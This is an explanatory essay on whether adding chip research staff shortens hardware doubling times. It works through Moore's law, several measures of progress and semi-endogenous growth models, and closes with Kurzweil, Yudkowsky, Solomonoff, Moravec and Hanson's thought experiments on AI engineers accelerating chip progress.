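# Does research effort drive hardware progress? Evidence on whether doubling R&amp;D staff shortens doubling times

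## Moore's law, research effort and the three hypotheses

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires joining them. The largest chips of the mid-2020s carry more than a hundred billion transistors. Factories make chips side by side on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept roughly that pace for decades while research effort grew many times over. People disagree about how the two are connected, including whether twice as many researchers would have made the doublings come sooner.

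A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology: the machines, materials and design rules that a factory uses together. Node names once roughly matched a physical length, but according to the trade site Design & Reuse, they became labels for generations after about 28 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Gates were close to 30 nanometres long at the 28-nanometre node and still 10 to 12 nanometres long at the node sold as "5 nm". In the current 2-nanometre class, neighbouring gates sit about 48 nanometres apart, according to the industry roadmap described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, labels its nodes N5, N3 and N2, and then A16 and A14, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. New nodes used to arrive about every two years and now take about three.

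### Who does the research

Manufacturing research is the work of creating the next node: finer printing, new transistor shapes, new materials, fewer defects. Chip design research takes the transistors a node offers and looks for better ways to arrange them. A good example of design research is the Tensor Core, a circuit that Nvidia, a company that designs chips and has others make them, introduced in 2017. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers with 64 multiply-and-add operations in a single tick of the chip's clock. Together with hardware for 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia had added a year earlier, it raised performance at that precision (the usual one for AI work at the time) about tenfold, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

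Few chipmakers still do manufacturing research at the frontier. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026; the remaining three are TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Much of the work has moved to equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose newest machines for printing patterns on silicon cost around $380 million each. Nvidia, AMD and Apple do design research, as do Google and Amazon, whose chips go mostly into their own data centres. Some research is done by laboratories that sell no chips of their own. Imec, a publicly funded research centre in Belgium, develops future nodes jointly with TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASML and Nvidia. IBM still invents transistor designs, and More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) names the Japanese start-up Rapidus as the only direct licensee of its 2-nanometre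 technology.

Chip manufacturing and design have become harder to separate. Since about the 20-nanometre node, according to *CMOS 2.0* (2025), engineers have developed the transistor together with the standard cell (a small ready-made block of logic used to build chips), a practice called design-technology co-optimisation. Anyone counting only the researchers responsible for denser chips therefore has to decide how to count the many people who work on both.

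### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, based his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) on cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

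Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, broke this growth down by source. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which multiply to 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly less space wasted between components. This was more than either larger chips or finer lines had contributed, but Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He now forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

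So the two-year figure began as a prediction that one source of progress would run out. Moore's text repeatedly links progress to effort, although his charts have only the date on the horizontal axis and can be read as claiming that progress depends on time alone. In 1965 he wrote that engineering alone could raise the share of working chips as high as was economically justified. In 1975 he expected defects to keep falling for as long as the gain was worth the work.

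The forecast later became a target. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, with engineers under pressure to deliver the breakthroughs that would keep the industry on schedule. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, because if firms spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule, the pace would be steady whether or not effort matters.

### Four measures of hardware progress

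For about thirty years, the choice of how to measure hardware progress made little difference. Robert Dennard of IBM had shown in 1974 that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, so each reduction in size made chips denser, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient at the same time. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, and the usual measures of progress have since diverged widely.

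Growth in transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, has slowed a great deal. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, already put the doubling time at more than three years. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on a forecast from late 2021, found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020, which implies one doubling in eleven or twelve years. That figure probably overstates the slowdown, since the M1 was ahead of the trend when it came out. But the next step is also small. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the density of TSMC's N2 at a little over 1.15 times that of the node before it, and at 15% every three years, density would take fifteen years to double. Imec's plans imply somewhat faster growth. Under them, the height of a standard cell multiplied by the spacing between gates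 would shrink 3.25-fold between the 2-nanometre class and 2038, doubling density every seven years or so. A doubling time of around a decade is a fair summary of the recent pace, with a wide margin on both sides.

Memory is in a worse state than logic. According to *The Future of Memory* (2025), the cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, can no longer shrink, and the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has been flat for over a decade.

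The steep decline in transistor prices that Moore described has stopped, so the price no longer has a halving time. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. The estimate comes from a proprietary model, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures. Reports of N2 wafer prices disagree. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) relays a figure about 66% above the previous node, whereas *Great news for phone buyers* (PhoneArena) puts the rise at only 10% to 20%. With 15% more transistors in the same area, a 66% rise would make each transistor 44% more expensive, while a 10% to 20% rise would keep its price within about 4% of the previous node's.

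Computation per dollar shows a very different trend. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the ratio grew 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same figure. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then nearly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period, 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, at 41% a year, doubling in about two years. Prices also include the seller's profit margin,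 which has little to do with research.

Computation per watt has held up best of the four. For the best Nvidia chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues find 55% annual growth in 16-bit performance per watt, a doubling time of 1.57 years. That happens to match the early rate in Koomey's law, under which computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years until about 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that energy per 16-bit operation fell 31% a year from 2016 to 2024, halving about every 1.9 years. Most of that gain came early, with energy per operation falling elevenfold between Nvidia's 2016 and 2020 chips and about threefold from 2020 to 2024.

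Nvidia's variant, "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, gives a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that nobody can keep halving the number of bits.

Density doubles in about a decade and computation per dollar in under two years, so the choice of measure can determine whether chip research appears to be doing badly or well. The measure also has to match the researchers being counted. Much of the recent gain in computation per dollar came from designers, so dividing that gain by the research staff of chip factories would make the factories look far more productive than they are.

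### Counting research effort

The most direct measure of research effort is headcount, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development. It counts a new graduate the same as a veteran and leaves out the test wafers, machine time and software they use. Spending reflects all of this and is easier to find in company accounts. But salaries rise over the decades, and a budget that grows only as fast as salaries pays for no extra research.

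Economists therefore usually divide spending by the wage of skilled workers to get a number of "effective researchers". Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year when a skilled worker earns $100,000, which makes 10,000 effective researchers. A generation later it spends $4 billion and the wage is $200,000, which makes 20,000. Its actual research staff grows only from 6,000 to 9,000, because a larger share of the budget now goes to equipment. Its chips improve by 35% a year in both periods. Research productivity, the yearly percentage improvement divided by research effort, then falls by a third if effort is measured by headcount, by half if it is measured by effective researchers, and by three quarters if it is measured by raw spending.

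Under this definition, doubling the number of effective researchers means doubling everything the R&D budget buys, including laboratories, at unchanged wages. Hiring twice as many engineers to share the same machines is a smaller change and would presumably achieve less. If the whole industry doubled its budgets at once, some of the money would go into higher pay for its existing engineers.

Measured research effort also depends on which firms the count includes. A count of chipmakers' own researchers leaves out the engineers at ASML, although chipmakers pay for those engineers' work in the price of ASML's machines. As research moves from chipmakers to their suppliers, such a count would understate the growth in research effort.

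### Three hypotheses

Suppose an industry has 10,000 effective researchers and its chips improve at a continuous rate of 35% a year, so performance doubles about every two years. The number of researchers then doubles to 20,000 and stays there.

Under the calendar-time hypothesis, doubling R&D staff would leave the doubling time at two years. Hardware would improve at a fixed rate per year whatever the effort, perhaps because each generation has to be built and tested before the next can begin.

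Under the constant-productivity hypothesis, each researcher always contributes the same percentage improvement. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises the rate of improvement to 70% a year, and the doubling time falls to one year and stays there.

The diminishing-productivity hypothesis lies between these. More effort speeds up progress, but each doubling of performance takes more work than the last. Extra researchers make improvement faster for a while, but the industry then reaches the harder problems sooner and progress slows again. Chips remain ahead of where they would otherwise have been, by an amount that depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Trade analysts sometimes describe the industry this way. After a leading conference on transistor research, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*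 that "Massive research efforts yield small incremental gains." This is an impression from people close to the work, who did not measure the effort.

The phrase "constant R&D productivity" causes confusion because people use it for both the calendar-time and the constant-productivity hypothesis. Some mean that research across the whole industry delivers 35% every year, while others mean that each researcher delivers a constant amount. In the example, when the staff doubles to 20,000 researchers, the first group expects 35% a year and the second expects 70%. Research productivity as defined above, improvement divided by effort, is constant only under the constant-productivity hypothesis. Under the calendar-time hypothesis, doubling the staff cuts it in half.

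The historical record is hard to reconcile with the constant-productivity hypothesis, since research effort on chips rose about 18-fold from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s without anything like an 18-fold acceleration in progress. The record is much less useful for choosing between the other two hypotheses. The calendar-time hypothesis predicts a steady pace even with ever more researchers, but so does diminishing productivity if effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The recent slowdown in density growth does count against the strictest calendar-time view, because a rate fixed per year should not fall. A defender could reply that computation per dollar is the measure that matters, and that its growth has continued.

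The answer matters for forecasts in which AI systems do chip research, because these systems would suddenly increase research effort by a very large amount. If the pace of progress depends only on the calendar, adding a million AI engineers would not change it. If each researcher's contribution is constant, adding them would permanently speed up progress in proportion to the added effort. If research productivity diminishes, the outcome depends on whether better chips allow AI research effort to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

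## What growth theory predicts when research staff doubles

Economists who study long-run growth have an equation that can express all three hypotheses. They built it for whole economies, where the technology in question is a country's overall productivity, but it works just as well for a single technology such as chips. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones:

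(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

### The equation term by term

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side is the yearly growth rate of A, which is the amount A rises in a year divided by A. In the running example it is 35%.

S is research effort, counted in effective researchers. The exponent λ sets how strongly the growth rate responds to S. If λ is 1, doubling the number of effective researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by the square root of two, about 1.41. If λ is 0, S^λ is always 1, so hiring has no effect.

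The term A^(−β) represents how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. With β at 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies this term by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the growth rate from the same number of researchers falls by 13%. After five doublings, the growth rate has halved.

The constant θ sets the scale. If 10,000 researchers produce 35% growth a year when A and λ are both 1, then θ is 0.000035, and each researcher contributes 0.0035 percentage points a year.

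Even when β is positive, engineers can add more transistors each year than they did the year before. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A makes the yearly gain in transistors proportional to A^(1−β). With β at 0.2, a team of fixed size adds 74% more transistors a year after the transistor count doubles, but it would have to add 100% more to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, writes the exponent 1 − β as φ, with a positive φ meaning that past discoveries help today's researchers and a negative φ meaning that they get in the way. For chips, φ is 0.8, well above 0.

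Each of the three hypotheses corresponds to a choice of λ and β. In the calendar-time hypothesis, both are 0, so growth is θ. In the constant-productivity hypothesis, β is 0 and λ is 1, so growth is θS. In the diminishing-productivity hypothesis, both are above 0.

A looser version of the calendar view sets λ to 0 but keeps β above 0. Progress would then slow as the problems get harder, and hiring more researchers could not prevent it. Anyone who holds the calendar view and accepts that density growth has slowed would have to believe something like this.

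### Where the three versions come from

The constant-productivity version goes back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which set out to explain technological progress as the result of paid research. In Romer's model, A is the number of designs for new goods. Each new design lets a firm make a new product and adds to a stock of knowledge that all researchers can use at the same time. An engineer today has more of this knowledge to use, and so gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a hundred years ago.

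Romer assumed that the output of new designs is proportional to both the researchers' skills and the number of existing designs. The second assumption is the same as setting β to 0. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended it partly for convenience and partly because, in 1990, he saw no evidence from recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He considered whether they were, or ever would be, an empirical question.

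Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data contradicted the assumption that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. If it were, a growing research workforce should make growth accelerate, but growth in the industrialised countries had not accelerated. For chips, the same assumption implies that the 18-fold rise in research effort should have cut the doubling time to about forty days.

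Jones kept Romer's framework but allowed β to be greater than 0. Research still drives progress, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research workforce can grow, and ultimately on population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

One explanation for a positive β treats research as a search. In Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers sample possible production techniques at random, and a find matters only if it beats the best technique so far. If the pool of techniques never changes, the hundredth draw has a one in a hundred chance of being the best yet and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance, so steady progress takes ever more draws. Kortum wanted to explain why US patenting and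 productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. The model reproduces this pattern for suitable distributions of techniques.

An earlier version of the work, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1994), adds a reason why firms keep paying for research as inventions become more expensive to find. Each patented invention is a percentage improvement, so it is worth more in a larger economy, which justifies the higher cost. Something similar may be true of chips, whose market has grown enormously.

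Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, addressed the same puzzle with an explicit index of difficulty. A firm's yearly chance of a breakthrough is proportional to its number of researchers divided by the index, which rises as research goes on. Li (1998), in a comment with the same title, objected that the index rises even in years when every project fails. Repeated failures should not make the next computer chip harder to develop, though a success may well do so.

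Li's second finding is that rising difficulty alone does not stop growth from accelerating as the workforce expands. If researchers become more capable in full proportion to the knowledge gained from past research, this offsets the rising difficulty and the model behaves like Romer's again. Growth stops accelerating only if their capability rises less than proportionally, which is the condition Jones had already imposed. β therefore reflects the net effect of harder problems and the better tools and understanding that engineers bring to them.

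Other economists have defended the assumption of constant research productivity by arguing that research spreads across more products as the workforce grows. In these models, as Jones describes them in the 1998 review, a larger workforce develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and each product keeps improving at a constant rate. If chip research staff doubled, the doubling time of existing processors would not change if the new staff worked on new kinds of chip, but it would permanently halve if they worked on the existing processors. The models require the number of products to grow exactly in line with population. If it grows more slowly, economic growth accelerates again, and if it grows faster, the long-run growth rate again depends on population growth.

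### How growth stays steady

Dividing ln 2, about 0.693, by the growth rate gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / (θ · A^(−β) · S^λ)

At 35% a year, the doubling time is 1.98 years. The formula uses the growth rate at one moment, so if growth is slowing, the next doubling takes slightly longer than that.

For the doubling time to stay the same from year to year, the right-hand side of the law of motion has to stay the same too. Write g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_S for the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort pushes the right-hand side up by λ·g_S a year, and rising difficulty pulls it down by β·g_A a year. The two balance when

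g_A = λ · g_S / β

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts β for chips at 0.2, assuming λ is 1. With effort growing 7% a year, the formula gives 7% / 0.2 = 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

Growth also tends to return to 35%, because difficulty rises faster than effort when growth is above that rate and more slowly than effort when growth is below it. A one-off change in staffing therefore cannot shift the growth rate permanently. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues' *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model with physical capital and research budgets. In that model, devoting more to research raises the level of output and speeds growth for a while, but leaves the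 long-run rate unchanged. The model can also alternate between fast and slow innovation, but only if past discoveries strongly hinder new ones, with β well above 1, which is far higher than the value for chips.

Research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. If its growth fell from 7% to 1% a year, chip improvement would gradually fall towards 5% a year, a doubling time of about 14 years. A long record of steady growth is little evidence against such a slowdown, because a trend can hold for decades while depending on an expansion that has to end. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, points out that a rising share of resources in research should raise growth temporarily and the level of income permanently, yet US income per person had stayed close to a constant trend for more than a century while research intensity rose.

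### Doubling the staff once

The industry in this example has 10,000 effective researchers, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2. Its research effort grows 7% a year and its chips improve 35% a year. If its staff doubles overnight to 20,000 and effort keeps growing 7% a year, it will always have twice the staff it would otherwise have had.

The growth rate jumps to 70% and the doubling time drops from two years to one. The growth rate then starts falling immediately. The doubling time is 1.3 years after five years, about 1.5 after ten, and about 1.7 after twenty, and it eventually returns to two years.

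The technology stays ahead of where it would have been, though. Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion exactly and find that, when λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to the industry's total researcher-years. If A is 1 on the day of the doubling, A^β after t years is e^(0.07t) without the extra staff and 2e^(0.07t) − 1 with them. The ratio of the second to the first climbs from 1 towards 2. Since A is A^β raised to the fifth power, chips end up 2^5, or 32, times better than they would have been, which amounts to five extra doublings.

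This number is r, the return to research, which is λ divided by β. It is five here because doubling the staff doubles the growth rate, and it takes five extra doublings of the technology to halve research productivity and cancel the effect.

When research effort grows 7% a year, it doubles in ten years. Doubling the staff today therefore gives the industry the workforce it would have had ten years later, and its chips gradually catch up to where they would have been ten years later. At two years per doubling, that is a gain of five doublings. In the first decade the industry gets about eight doublings instead of five, so around three of the extra doublings arrive by then, and the other two take several more decades.

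### Freezing the staff after the doubling

The result depends on research effort continuing to grow. If the industry instead doubles its staff from 10,000 to 20,000 researchers and then stops expanding, growth again jumps to 70% but then falls toward zero. It is back to 35% after about seven years and down to 18% after twenty, when the doubling time is 3.8 years.

After about 18 years, an industry that skipped the doubling and grew its research staff 7% a year from 10,000 would overtake one that doubled to 20,000 and stayed there. By then it would have about 35,000 researchers. The doubling still brings a lasting gain over an industry frozen at 10,000, and that gain also approaches five doublings. But an industry that doubles its research staff by using up the next decade's planned hiring gets a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

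### Same history, different λ

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, and effort again grows 7% a year, steady growth is 0.5 times 7% divided by 0.1, or 35%, the same as before. An observer with fifty years of steady growth data could not tell this industry from the first.

The two industries respond differently when the staff doubles. In the second industry, the growth rate rises only to about 50% and the doubling time falls to 1.4 years, compared with one year in the first. But because β is also half as large, progress uses up the opportunities more slowly and the boost fades more slowly. The eventual gain is five doublings in both industries, but half of it arrives in about eight years in the first and about seventeen in the second.

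The table applies the same experiment to five industries. In each, chips have been improving 35% a year while research effort grew 7% a year. The staff then doubles once, and effort goes on growing at 7% a year. The first row is the calendar-time case, in which the doubling has no effect.

| λ | β | Doubling time just after (years) | Doubling time ten years later (years) | Extra doublings after ten years | Extra doublings eventually |
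|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5 |

All five have identical histories. If technology and effort have both grown at constant rates, the only thing we can estimate from the record is the ratio λ/β, which is 35 divided by 7. Erdil and colleagues explain that two exponentially growing series are perfectly correlated, so a regression can estimate r but not the separate exponents. Real growth rates vary slightly, but this helps only a little. For US productivity and research effort, the correlation is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

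Bloom and colleagues' robustness check also leaves the ratio of λ to β unchanged. With λ at 1, they find that research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year. With λ at 0.75, it fell 5.1% a year. Dividing each rate by 35% gives a β of 0.19 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so β falls by a quarter, just as λ does.

Even the ratio requires assuming that λ is above 0. In the table's first row, the 35% and the 7% are unrelated, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless five. The second row is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on r. Its return to research is five, as in the main example, but λ is so small that progress in practice depends on time rather than staff. Ten years of doubled staff produce a third of one extra doubling, and half of the eventual gain takes almost a century to arrive.

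Researchers can therefore use an estimate of r to predict how far ahead chips would eventually be. The fall in doubling time over the first few years depends only on λ, because doubling the staff multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ before difficulty has had time to build up. To estimate λ, researchers need periods when effort or progress departed from its trend, or other evidence of what extra engineers can do.

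### Why λ may not be 1

The usual reason for expecting λ below 1 is duplication. If ten teams are already trying to fix the same defect, an eleventh will often find what one of the others was about to find. Economists call this stepping on toes. Firms also hire the best people first, so the next 10,000 engineers would be weaker than the first 10,000. Finally, some steps have to wait for others, which limits how much work can go on in parallel.

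Weaker recruits are less of a concern when research effort is measured as spending divided by wages. Bloom and colleagues note that less able researchers earn less, so this measure already counts them as fewer effective researchers. This is one of their reasons for using λ = 1 as their main case. The adjustment works only to the extent that wages track ability, and it doesn't correct for duplicated research.

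Duplication pushes λ below 1 only if the wasted share of research effort grows with the workforce. If half the effort is wasted at both 10,000 and 20,000 researchers, doubling the staff still doubles the useful work. Bloom and colleagues cite a model by Joseph Zeira in which firms racing for patents duplicate one another's work, yet λ equals 1.

λ could even be above 1. Bloom and colleagues mention Michael Kremer's suggestion that researchers benefit from a larger network. Ten thousand people can form about 50 million pairs and 20,000 can form about 200 million, so doubling the staff quadruples the number of possible exchanges of ideas. In chips this effect is probably weak, because the manufacturers guard their methods and an engineer at TSMC cannot compare notes with one at Samsung. It would be strongest at shared laboratories such as Imec.

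The value of λ may also depend on how quickly the staff grows. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to reduce the gains more if an industry tries to double its research in a single year than if it expands gradually, giving universities time to train people and managers time to divide up the work. If so, λ would be lower in the first years after a sudden doubling than over the industry's long expansion. The doubling time would at first fall to perhaps 1.4 years, rather than the one year implied by the long-run λ, and progress would then speed up as the new staff settled in.

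Estimates of λ vary widely, and few are about chips. In a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which suggests that λ is below 1.

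## Thought experiments: more engineers, faster engineers

λ cannot be estimated from a steady record, so several writers have reasoned about research effort from imagined cases far outside that record. Most involve engineers who think faster, which may affect progress quite differently from adding more engineers.

### Kurzweil's trend and Yudkowsky's engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recounts an exchange with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2001. Kurzweil had drawn Moore's law as a single trend running past the point where a $1,000 computer matches a human brain, and on to a thousand and then a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of such minds. He also seemed to suggest that the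 difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the minds' ability to improve them.

Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards. The pace of chip improvement "should be a function of the engineers", so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. The old pace would continue only if the problems became much harder just as AI systems took over the research, which would be a strange coincidence.

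Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot, and Kurzweil's written position is different. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. Speed kept rising through five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. This is a fair reason to trust the trend more than the prospects of any one technology, but it isn't evidence that effort is irrelevant, because people were working on computers throughout. The pace also changed. By Kurzweil's figures, the doubling time was three years before 1950, two years by the 1960s and about one year by 2001.

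Kurzweil's model of this history has two equations. V is computing power per dollar, W is the knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount spent on computing:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Substituting the first into the second gives a growth rate for W of c₁c₂N, so doubling N doubles the growth rate. This is the constant-productivity hypothesis with computers in place of researchers. The growth rate changes over time only because Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially at a fixed rate. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asks why N should not grow faster as knowledge improves, and notes that any such feedback would make the model reach infinity at a definite date.

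In the same essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, and concludes that for them "One year would be like a millennium." So Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree, at least nominally, that faster minds would speed up progress.

### Calendar time and thinking time

Human brains have run at the same speed for the whole history of computing, so each engineer has done one year of thinking per calendar year. Two different laws therefore fit the data equally well. In the first, chips double every 18 months of calendar time, and in the second, they double every 18 months of engineers' thinking time. We could distinguish the two only with data from engineers who think at a different speed.

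In his blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines chip engineers who are simulated human minds running on the chips they design. The customers, factories and robots around them speed up too. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of thinking take nine calendar months, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, by which time the chips are infinitely fast.

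To derive this with calculus, let t be calendar time and y the thinking time that has passed, in units chosen so that chip speed grows as e^y. Since the engineers run at the speed of the chips, thinking time accumulates at the rate

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C. With a starting doubling time of 18 months, C is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This is earlier than the 36 months given by the simple series because the engineers speed up continuously instead of only at the end of each doubling.

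Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Infinite computation in a finite time is physically impossible, and progress could stall long before any physical limit. By 2013 he expected Moore's law to matter little to self-improving AI systems, since they could rewrite their software far faster than anyone could build a chip factory. He wanted to keep only the conclusion that chips would improve faster if the researchers did.

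The model leaves out rising difficulty, but adding it changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose the number of engineers is fixed and they think at a speed proportional to A, the level of chip technology. Their percentage progress per year of thinking falls as A^(−β), but the amount of thinking they do in a calendar year rises in proportion to A, so percentage growth per calendar year is proportional to A^(1−β). With β at 0.2, growth still accelerates, and A reaches infinity after about 32 months instead of 26.

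Only a β of 1 or more would prevent the runaway. If β had been 1 in the past, with λ also at 1, research effort growing 7% a year would have improved chips by 7% a year, far short of 35%. So the record supports Yudkowsky's claim that no steadily rising difficulty could cancel the speed-up. Yudkowsky slightly overstates the case by saying that such difficulty would have held human engineers to less than exponential progress, which would be true only if their numbers had never grown.

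### Solomonoff and Moravec

The first version of this argument was about more researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the existing community of computer scientists. Once machines amounted to a second community of the same size, it would double every two years. In Solomonoff's equations, c is the size of the whole community, with the human part set to 1, and x is computing power per dollar:

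dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

The first equation describes the purchase of artificial scientists, where R is yearly spending as a fraction of the initial cost of matching the human community. In the second equation, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to the size of the community, with k set at ln 2 / 4 to give the four-year doubling. Under these equations, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 years if R is 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years when R is 0.1.

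The second equation is the constant-productivity hypothesis again, so the effect of doubling R&D staff is built in as an assumption. Solomonoff offered no evidence for it, and it does not fit the 18-fold growth in chip research. But the runaway still occurs, after a longer time, if the law of motion with diminishing productivity replaces the second equation. The community still grows to infinity in a finite time as long as λ is greater than β.

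*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) gives a minimal version of the idea. It assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. Humans working alone at a steady pace add knowledge at a constant rate, which gives Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a definite date, as in Yudkowsky's model.

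Moravec, a roboticist, thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. But speed still becomes infinite in finite time under much weaker assumptions, such as V = W². It does not if speed is merely proportional to knowledge, V = W, which is what Kurzweil assumes.

But if V = W, as Kurzweil assumed, a fixed number of engineers without computers would improve chips by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage gain would shrink. Past exponential growth must then have come largely from computers helping with the research or from a growing workforce. Yudkowsky doubted that Intel's engineers relied on their computers that heavily, and asked how much they would slow down with much older ones.

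In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil defends the milder model by arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a finite universe. Sandberg has a good reply to this kind of objection. Equations for gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as a sign that the theory stops applying at that point. A growth model may likewise be accurate for years before it breaks down.

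### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky's post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the exchange. Hanson called the model of engineers running on their own chips "extremely stark" and pointed out that it omits the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Those models normally include capital, meaning factories and machines, and the saving that pays for it. The omission is serious for chips because the simulated engineers get new factories as fast as they can think of them, whereas real chipmakers have to finance each one and wait for it to be built.

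More broadly, Hanson argued that anyone can invent an abstraction such as "difficulty" or "recursion" and draw a dramatic curve from it. He thought new abstractions should prove useful on familiar cases, where people know enough to check them, before anyone applies them to the distant future.

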